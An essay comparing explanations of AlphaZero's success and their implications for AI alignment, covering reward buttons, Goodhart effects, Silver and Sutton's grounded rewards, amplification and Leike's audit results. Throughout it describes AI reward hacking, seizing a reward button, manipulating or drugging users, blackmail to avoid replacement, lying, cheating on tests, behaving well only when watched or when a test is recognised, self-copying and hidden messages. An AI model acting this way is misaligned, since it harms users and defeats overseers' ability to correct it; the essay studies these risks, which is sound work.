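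In Byrnes's main example, the person gives the AI a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, the person waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking or other "funny business". The person alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI should ask in advance if it is unsure. The delay also gives the police and the public time to notice problems. The person doesn't need business skill, because they only have to be able to hire people for fairly basic checks.

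This judge is much slower than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, and a billion-dollar success for each one would total $44 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Byrnes agrees that AlphaZero needed millions of rewards but denies that reinforcement learning always does. People did not need millions of attempts to reach the moon. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, someone can work out how to go back, including how to book a table and which bus to take.

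These examples rely on what people already know about rockets and buses. Byrnes's AI would also have a good understanding of the world before anyone pressed the button, for example from watching videos in a closed training environment. It would learn what to pursue from the presses, whereas AlphaZero also had to learn how to play from its wins and losses. The $1 billion case assumes that the AI has acquired its knowledge in some other way, so it doesn't show that a perfect judge can replace practice.

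### When the AI can reach the button

The AI is rewarded when the button is pressed, and doing the task is only one way to get it pressed. As long as the AI has no other way, more presses mean more of what the person wants. Once it can steal the button, manipulate the person or kidnap the person's children, it can get presses that way too. The person may judge as carefully as before, but the AI now has more actions available, as did the language models that could edit the file containing the chess position.

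Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of earning one button press through honest work and a 1% chance of seizing the button if it tries. If seizing the button also yields one press, honest work is far better. If it yields 1,000 presses, trying to seize it is worth 10 presses on average, compared with 0.9 for honest work. So an AI might try to take control even when it will probably fail. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently powerful AI would seize the button and might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. He calls rewarding an AI with button presses a terrible plan, and analyses it partly because he expects people to try it.

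Byrnes quotes a more elaborate version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI in this version values secret strings of numbers instead of button presses. Its operators hand out the strings one at a time and can quickly destroy them. The first string provides 99% of all the value the AI could ever get, the second provides 99% of the remainder, and so on. Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. Cooperation is then worth more than about 99% of the maximum and rebellion at most about 98%, so the AI cooperates. Later strings add so little value that stockpiling them isn't worth the risk.

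The margin is small. If the AI thought its operators had a 5% chance of breaking their promise, cooperation would be worth only about 0.95. Bostrom also points out that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. Byrnes considers the secret strings only slightly better than a button, and notes that researchers now rarely talk about simply giving an AI a final goal, which Bostrom's version requires.

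### A copy of the world with nothing to score it

Now suppose designers have a perfect copy of the world, which they can run and reset as often as they like, but no rule for scoring what happens in it. Timothy B. Lee objected in Understanding AI that a program that succeeds with a simulated car or rocket has solved a different, and probably much easier, problem than the real one. This objection wouldn't apply to a perfect copy, where a rocket would explode only if the real one would too.

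A program could use the copy to learn what each action leads to, which outcomes are possible and how to bring about any outcome that someone names, but it could not learn from the copy which outcome to choose.

If AlphaZero's chess simulator moved the pieces but never reported who won, the value network would have no result $z$ to predict. The search would have no basis for preferring one move to another, so the policy would learn to imitate choices that came mostly from its own random starting weights. Swapping the +1 for a win and the −1 for a loss would train the program to get itself checkmated, even with the same simulator.

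A perfect simulator would still help people write an objective. Quanta Magazine compares wording an objective for a self-driving car to wording a wish for a genie. Designers could see what an objective led to before using it, and reword it if necessary. They could also ask the simulated passengers and pedestrians what they thought of the result. But the designers would still have to decide whom to ask, how long to wait before asking, what to do if people disagreed, and how to turn the opinions into a score.

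People also couldn't inspect every outcome. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 33.6 million possible futures. One person would need 64 years to spend a minute on each, and a minute is very little time to judge a world. A program would have to select a few futures for people to look at, and its selection criterion would be an objective. If it selected the futures that looked best in a short summary, it might choose ones whose worst features the summary omitted.

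### Every program that fits in a gigabyte

A commenter on an AI safety forum suggested a way to find nearly perfect Go play without training anything, in an imaginary universe where people can run a computation for any finite number of steps. They play all the programs that fit in a gigabyte against one another from every possible Go position. A gigabyte is $2^{33}$ bits, so there are about $2^{2^{33}}$ programs, a number with more than 2.5 billion digits. They discard any program that exceeds an enormous time limit on a move. Then, for each position from which some program wins every game, they discard all the programs that don't win every game from it.

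The survivors play almost perfectly, but the commenter concludes that it is not clear whether it would be safe to pick one more or less at random and run it. Some of the programs might work out how their moves affect the world outside the game. Such a program would play perfectly in order to survive, but when two moves both won, it could choose between them for some other purpose. It might spell out a message to people watching the game, or alter the experiment's statistics to inspire a follow-up that, because of a bug, never woke anyone up.

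This experiment has an exact win condition and an exact simulator, with more practice than any real program could have. But the win condition ranks only the results of games, so two winning moves count as equal even if they affect the audience very differently. If a program had two winning moves at each of 100 turns, its choices could encode 100 bits, enough for a message of about 20 letters. An objective can therefore be exact for the game without covering the program's other effects.

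The danger depends on how common scheming programs are among the survivors. The commenter calls them reasonably common but gives no estimate, and there is a reason to doubt the claim. A simple program that checks every line of play might fill only a few kilobytes of the gigabyte, leaving the rest for meaningless padding. Each extra bit of program halves the number of ways to fill the remaining space. If a scheming program were 100 bits longer than a simple one, there would be about $10^{30}$ padded copies of the simple program for every padded copy of the scheming one. Nobody knows how long the shortest program of either kind is.

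### Choosing the best-looking of n options

A small model, which is only an illustration and doesn't estimate anything about AlphaZero, can combine an imperfect judge with a limited simulator. The simulator produces $n$ options, the judge scores them, and we take the highest-scoring one. The true values and the scores each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is $\rho$, so $\rho=1$ is a perfect judge and $\rho=0$ is a judge whose scores are unrelated to true value.

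For an option with score $u$, the expected true value is $\rho u$. If $m(n)$ is the average of the highest of $n$ scores, the chosen option's expected value is

$$\text{gain}=\rho\cdot m(n)$$

*Common Selection Scenarios*, a statistical guide on the writer Gwern's website, uses the same formula. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for $m(n)$, accurate for samples of up to 100 million:

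$$m(n)\approx\big(0.2069\ln(\ln n)+0.942\big)^4$$

This gives about 1.54 for 10 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected gains, in standard deviations of true value, are:

| | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect judge, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| Perfect judge, $\rho=1$ | 1.54 | 3.24 |

A perfect judge with 10 options does almost as well as the imperfect judge with 1,000. With only one option, the gain is zero even with a perfect judge. With $\rho=0$, the gain is zero however many options the simulator produces.

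In this model, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for success between the objective and the simulator. Suppose a project moves from the worst cell of the table to the best, gaining 2.47. If it improves the judge first, that step adds 0.77, or 31% of the gain, and the extra options then add 1.70. If it adds the options first, they contribute 0.85 and the better judge then contributes 1.62, or 66%. Averaging over the two orders, a standard method in game theory called the Shapley value, gives the judge 48%. That figure also depends on the starting point, and the judge's share would be larger if the project began with a worse judge.

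Increasing the number of options $n$ from one to 10 makes a large difference, but the gain grows slowly after that. Doubling $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 helps as much as increasing $n$ from 10 to about 580, although *Common Selection Scenarios* describes $n$ as typically the more critical variable.

The model leaves out learning. AlphaZero used each game to improve the next, whereas generating 44 million random players and keeping the best one would have gained only about 5.6 standard deviations. The model is closer to a single step of Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing.

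### When a few errors are enormous

In this model, having more options never hurts, because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Of the values at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least five above. A very high score therefore usually comes partly from true value and partly from error, since producing the same score by error alone would require a larger and even rarer error.

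Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, examined what happens with other distributions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as $V+X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an independent error. A heavy-tailed error is one whose extreme values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

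$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid V+X\ge t]=E[V]$$

As the required score $t$ rises, the expected true value of an option that reaches it falls back to the average over all options, so selecting for very high scores ends up no better than choosing at random.

For example, let true value be normal as before, and let the chance of an error larger than $x$ be $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 options, the best true value is usually a little over 3, but the largest error is typically between 30 and 40. The option with the largest error therefore nearly always wins, and its true value is close to average. The approximate gains are:

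| Options | Normal errors, $\rho=0.5$ | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.003 |

A larger search keeps finding better options when the judge's errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, going from 100 options to a million removes nearly all of the gain. The formula $\rho\cdot m(n)$ can't describe the heavy-tailed case, because these errors have infinite variance and so $\rho$ isn't defined. An exact objective has no errors, so a program that uses one can search any number of options without losing the gain this way.

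Keeping an AI close to its original behaviour may not stop it from earning high reward without being more useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models that learn from a reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of true value.

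This can happen with the error distribution in the last example, where outputs with errors above a million occur once in a trillion tries. Suppose a policy produces them once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 1,000, but its average true value hardly changes. The KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, because the policy's behaviour has changed so little.

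Thomas and Kwa point out that their assumption of independent errors is unrealistic. More ambitious plans may have larger effects and also be harder to judge, although some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. Selecting for a high score is never worse than choosing at random if the errors are independent, but it can be worse if they are not, even when the judge is unbiased. A review below their article uses smiling faces as an example. Smiles are ordinarily a good sign that people are happy, but a search for the world with the most smiles could find one where lifelike models of people far outnumber people, and nobody could judge happiness there by counting smiles.

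## What each explanation implies for aligning AI in the real world

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its designers or users want. How hard that will be outside games depends partly on why AlphaZero succeeded. If the exact objective mattered most, developers of real-world AI lack the kind of objective that made AlphaZero safe to optimise. If the simulator mattered most, AI should learn slowly in the real world, and people should have time to correct it. If both advantages only made up for weak learning algorithms, better algorithms could make up for the lack of either one.

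Much of the argument has been about *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. They write that earlier game-playing agents did not move beyond simulated problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. This explanation combines the effects of the objective and the simulator.

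### If the exact objective mattered most

AlphaZero's designers could train it as hard as they liked, because a higher score always meant more of what they wanted. Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to do this safely with a powerful AI in the real world. Programmers have to write the reward in code, and Byrnes knows of no code for "support human well-being" that a capable AI couldn't exploit.

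Even the right reward might not be enough to align an AI. An AI that plans ahead has to judge a plan before carrying it out, so it relies on a learned prediction of the reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Byrnes points out that many people refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted, and that some alcoholics take a medicine to help them stop wanting alcohol. These people act against their brain's reward system, and an AI might similarly act against the reward its designers chose.

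KataGo made a similar error with rings of stones, despite its exact win condition. Its developer could add such positions to its training. But if an AI overrated a plan to copy itself onto outside computers, the correction would come too late.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay drew a hopeful conclusion from the importance of exact objectives. AlphaZero learned in a game whose designers could easily rule out cheating. On tasks that allow cheating, the commenter suggested, more reinforcement learning might only produce better cheats. Suppose a company sets a million AI researchers to work on improving AI. They write papers that look good but whose methods don't work, and every patch fails as the company scales up training. Progress then stops until someone learns how to specify what a good result is. If reward hacking limits capability in this way, developers will have to solve much of the specification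 problem before AI becomes extremely capable, and they could use the solution for alignment too.

Byrnes replied that developers can fix such failures one at a time. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For the boat that circled in CoastRunners, they could add rewards for passing points along the course. For the AI researchers, they could check that a method works before rewarding the paper. A fault that nobody notices won't stop the company from making money.

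This debugging stops working once an AI can plan around it. Byrnes compares such planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. An AI that wants something its programmers don't, and expects them to edit it if they find out, has a reason to behave well while they are watching. So debugging removes the failures people can see but may leave the most dangerous ones.

The commenter objected that having people check the AI's work would remove most of the value of automation and limit AI to work that experts can judge. Byrnes answered that judging a product takes much less skill than making it. People know whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to manufacture one, and his reward button would work for such tasks. But he didn't think the button would work for alignment research, because an AI rewarded for convincing people would learn to be convincing. Alignment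 researchers have disagreed for years, so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing. The commenter thought checking is much easier than solving in many fields, and considered this their main disagreement.

Later evidence counts partly against both Byrnes and the commenter. Byrnes expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon, without new ideas, but cheating was still a serious problem in METR's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The commenter hoped cheating might stop models from becoming more capable, but it has not. It could still limit progress on tasks without clear tests, since METR's evidence of faster progress covers only well-specified tasks.

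Another commenter pointed out that the timing matters. If reward hacking becomes unfixable before AI can do AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. If it becomes unfixable well after that, AI may already have helped solve alignment. The dangerous case is AI that can automate AI research but not alignment research. That seems quite possible, because a benchmark score is easier to check than an argument that a system is safe.

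### If the simulator mattered most

If AlphaZero succeeded mainly because it could practise so much, AI should improve much more slowly wherever it has to act and wait for results. A robot, for example, can't try a million ways to screw on a bottle cap overnight. Silver and Sutton think this delay may be a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Even if AI helps to design a new drug, the drug still has to go through trials in people. Timothy B. Lee's argument about simulators supports them, because the data needed to build an accurate simulator also has to come from the real world.

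A simple formula shows how strong the brake might be. Let $f$ be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the real world, and suppose AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/k}$$

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If AI makes the other work 100 times faster, the project still takes just over six years, so it is only about 1.7 times faster. For a software project that spends 1% of its time waiting, the same AI would make the whole project about 50 times faster.

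Learned models can reduce the time an agent spends waiting for real-world outcomes. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with a model that predicts the results of their actions, such as how a user's heart rate and sleep will change after the agent recommends joining a gym. The amount of real experience such a model needs depends on the task. The racing drone Swift needed only a little, but Waymo's cars need far more.

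Companies can also collect real experience in parallel. Ten thousand robots working day and night would gather about 27 years of experience every day. They could learn a lot about bottle caps, but they would still have to wait ten years to observe the ten-year effects of their actions.

The slowness of real-world practice only weakly limits AI in digital work, which includes much of AI research. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, but this did not prevent the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. An AI also wouldn't need a robot to copy itself onto other computers. AI could therefore become dangerous through skills it can practise quickly, while its physical skills lag behind.

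Slower learning also slows down the people who judge the results. If a health recommendation does harm after five years, the AI's designers can't correct the reward for it before then unless they can predict the harm. More time helps only if the designers can use it to find out what is wrong and the AI doesn't hide the problem.

### Rehearsing alignment in simulation

AlphaZero practised millions of games before a match, so perhaps developers could put an AI through millions of simulated emergencies before it meets a real one. Anthropic already does something similar, called automated auditing, which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher there, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One AI model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI that faces shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to get a target model to misbehave. A third model judges the resulting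 record. Leike calls this the best measure available, though very imperfect.

Automated auditing provides plenty of practice, but the objective is a proxy because the judge is a language model that can make mistakes. The simulator is also inexact, and finding rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. A model that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still fail about 0.03% of the time, or 300,000 times in a billion uses.

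Even that bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A chess program has no reason to play differently in practice, but a language model may recognise a test and behave better. Let $q$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and let $d$ be the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is

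$$q_{\text{test}}=(1-d)\,q$$

A model that misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but never when it recognises a test, would fail only 0.5% of tests if it recognised 90% of them, and none if it recognised them all.

Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement Anthropic measured in 2025. His team removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed them much less often and was also much less misaligned. If Opus 4.5 had behaved well only because it noticed tests, it should have looked worse after this change. A later result is less reassuring because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when told in the prompt that a task was part of a benchmark.

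Rehearsal in simulation seems most useful for failures that a model doesn't try to hide, such as giving bad advice in an unusual situation. It is least reliable for an AI that would misbehave only if it believed it could get away with it, because the simulation would have to convince the AI of that.

### If both made up for weak algorithms

Byrnes thinks AlphaZero needed its advantages because researchers had not invented better learning algorithms, and still haven't. He offered people as a counterexample when the hopeful commenter credited AlphaZero's success to unhackable games. In his view, the brain also learns by reinforcement, in the real world and with fairly modest computing power. People can pursue distant goals and sometimes succeed at something new on the first try, such as escaping from prison. An AI with an algorithm this good would not need a game's rules or a score after every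 attempt.

A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience. OpenAI's robot hand practised in simulation for nearly 1,000 times as long to learn to handle one puzzle. Physics World reports that Silver makes a similar comparison in his talks, showing a sped-up video of a baby crawling round a room and picking up toys.

But a baby doesn't start from random weights. The commenter argued that evolution had used at least $10^{42}$ computing operations to make people good at learning, far more than any company could afford. Byrnes thinks a person's lifetime is the right comparison, because developers only need the algorithm that evolution produced and don't have to find it the same way. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how hard the algorithm will be to find. A person's 117,000 hours also include much that they learned from other people's experience.

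Results from games offer some support for Byrnes. Better algorithms let EfficientZero learn from far less play than DQN, and let Tesauro's networks learn more from backgammon than hill-climbing did. But both programs practised in exact simulators, and neither result shows that an algorithm can do without a clear score.

Genewein (2026) also takes the possibility of new algorithms seriously, listing technological paradigm shifts in *What comes after AGI?* as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models with more data, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

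If Byrnes is right, neither a vague goal nor a shortage of practice will limit AI's capability for long. But a better algorithm would not specify what an AI should aim for, so the lack of an exact objective would still be a problem for alignment.

### Rewards from experience, adjusted by users

Silver and Sutton propose a way to train AI in the real world without an exact objective. They criticise the usual practice of having people score an AI's answer before anyone has tried it. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it may reject one that is better than any they know. Silver and Sutton would have someone bake the cake and use their report of whether it tasted good as the reward. They call such rewards grounded because they measure what happened. Other examples are exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

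No single measurement would make a good general assistant, so a neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $x_i$, and the system looks for the weights $w_i$ that make the user most satisfied:

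$$\max_{w}\;U(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that earns the most reward under the weights $w$, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with the result.

Suppose the reward is one point for every 1,000 steps and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 10,000 steps and seven hours of sleep scores 17, while one with 14,000 steps and five hours scores 19, so the assistant encourages the user to stay up and walk. When the user complains of being tired, the network raises the reward for each hour of sleep to three points. The first day now scores 31 and the second 29, so the assistant encourages the user to sleep instead. In this way, a few complaints can guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

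Silver and Sutton argue that this would make mistakes correctable. If an AI told to make paperclips began to distress people, the system could change the reward long before the AI used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes objects that a powerful AI could exploit every reward the system could choose. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker and record 100,000 false steps a day. That would earn 100 points under either set of weights in the fitness example, far more than real exercise. It could also drug the user to increase sleep, or use threats to keep them exercising constantly. An AI with five years to improve someone's Spanish could bribe the examiner. For a system that combines 100 measurements,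 Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a clever method of choosing doesn't help because every choice is bad.

User feedback could stop the paint shaker if the user noticed it and could still change the reward. But an AI maximising its current reward would have a reason to prevent the change. If the reward were the user's satisfaction, the AI could get more reward by manipulating or forcing the user into reporting satisfaction.

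Byrnes also considers giving the AI only short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. That would reduce the incentive to seize power but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He still thinks a safe reward probably exists, and is looking for one by studying how the human brain makes people care about each other.

For an AI that can't overpower or deceive its users, Silver and Sutton's method could work well. It resembles the debugging that Byrnes himself expects to keep working for a while, and it would catch problems that a fixed reward would miss. But it relies on people noticing mistakes and being able to correct them, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how people could still do this with the superhuman agents they predict.

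### What Ineffable Intelligence plans to build

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, and wants to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In April the company raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding). The British Business Bank contributed $20 million, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says the company's systems will interact with their environment and test ideas instead of training only on existing data.

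Two of the investors, Huang and Lin, describe a more radical plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They say the company's "superlearner" will have no pre-training, will not imitate people, and will learn everything, from basic movement to scientific discovery, in "a world built to teach it". A job listing on Fast AI Jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, also suggests that the company plans to build simulators.

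*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June, Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that reached the top level of play in the video game StarCraft II.

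This plan seems closer to AlphaZero than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which emphasised learning in the real world. A company that builds a simulated world can choose both the rules and the score, so it could give an AI exact objectives and as much practice as its chips allow. The slowness of physical experience would then be a weaker natural brake on the AI's learning. But the AI would still have to apply what it had learned to the real world, whose rules nobody wrote. Huang and Lin don't explain what the AI will be rewarded for.

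A superlearner could discover a great deal of mathematics without human data, because a proof doesn't depend on human customs, but it could not learn from mathematics how people want it to treat them. Similarly, self-play in Diplomacy did not teach DORA the conventions that people follow.

### Copying AlphaGo Zero without its reward

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2017) suggested a way to copy AlphaGo Zero's training without needing a reward. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate its own search. Christiano would keep this loop but replace the search for the highest score with a different method of improvement, such as letting the AI think for longer.

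Let $A_n$ be the current AI. To answer a hard question, the method calls $A_n$ many times, perhaps to break the question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. Christiano calls this amplification. Training then produces a new AI that gives the combined answer directly, a step known as distillation:

$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(A_n)\big)$$

Suppose the first AI is asked whether a city should build a bridge. It might estimate the cost, the traffic and the effect on ferries separately, then weigh them up. The next AI would learn to give an equally good answer in one step, and could be called many times to answer harder questions.

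Christiano hopes this could preserve alignment. If the first AI wants roughly what people want, and thinking for longer makes it more capable without changing what it wants, each new AI should also be aligned. Nobody would have to write a formula for human values. Searching for plans that maximise a simple score in the real world would not preserve alignment, because a better search would exploit the score more effectively.

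Commenters on the post worried mainly that distillation might change the AI's goals and that making the AI safe could take a lot of resources. One commenter imagined OpenAI building either the most capable AI it could or an aligned one by a narrow version of Christiano's method. They gave only a 5% chance that the aligned AI would take at most twice as long to build as the most capable one, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. In another 2017 post, Christiano had estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50% that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents of one common type.

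The other difficulty is that an AI that combines its own answers has no outside check, so it could become more confident in a mistake. A game of Go always ends with a real winner, so even if both players choose bad moves, the result gives the program information that did not come from its own evaluations. A participant in the discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect.

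Small errors could also build up. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be only about 37%. So instead of writing an exact objective, people would have to find an improvement step they can trust almost completely. That may be easier, since they can examine one step at a time. But AlphaGo Zero isn't evidence that such a step exists, because its own improvement step relied on the win condition.

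### Leike's case for optimism

Leike bases his January 2026 case for optimism on language models that companies had already trained. Early models with a lot of reinforcement learning had worried him. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, o3 lied, and in experiments most such models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. But measured misalignment fell over six months in 2025, even as companies increased reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 (September) did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

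Anthropic used fairly simple remedies to stop models from blackmailing people or doing similar things when acting on their own. It added some training examples, reinforcement-learning tasks and data for its reward models. Leike reports that the measured rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. An inexact objective was therefore good enough to correct some serious faults, at least as far as Anthropic could measure them.

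Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He thinks the problem of aligning AI that people can't follow is still unsolved, and says his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers. His plan is for developers to build an AI about as good at alignment research as people are, check its work while they can still understand it, and have it find out how to align its successors, rather than solve that problem directly themselves.

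Some alignment research already has a measurable score to improve. In one type of experiment, a weak model supervises a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of the performance gap between the two the training recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect supervision but reaches 75% with the weak supervisor, the training has recovered three-quarters of the gap. An AI can run many such experiments and keep what works, much as it can when trying to speed up a GPU kernel. Leike hopes that such measurable tasks, with repeated checks of the most interesting results, will make up for poor research judgement.

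A commenter replied that copies of one AI would make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all ten would miss it only once in about 10 million cases. Ten copies that always made the same mistakes would miss it 20% of the time. The commenter added that every part of research requires judgement, including deciding what to plot and which results to mention, so people can't check each judgement separately.

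Byrnes (2025) mainly disagrees about how far evidence from language models applies to later AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that today's models seem nice because they learned to imitate people, and that most people who act kindly aren't secretly planning to betray anyone. He illustrates the importance of imitation with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. A model with random weights might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, one trained on human text with probability 0.1%, and one with further training, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with probability 30%. In this example, training on human text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increases.

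Selecting for good behaviour can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end once betrayal became advantageous, because they look the same. Suppose that, of every 100 possible behaviours, 60 are reliably kind, three are kind only until betrayal would be advantageous, and 37 are openly bad. Training that removes the openly bad ones leaves the ratio of reliably kind to conditionally kind behaviours unchanged at 20 to one. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to worsen this ratio, because it rewards success by any means. An AI trained without imitation would not start with the favourable ratio.

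Leike's results are evidence against the worst version of this prediction for language models, since the models improved a lot despite more reinforcement learning. Byrnes had allowed for some improvement as companies fixed training tasks that rewarded cheating. But Leike's results are much less reassuring about a system like Ineffable's superlearner, which would have no human text to imitate.
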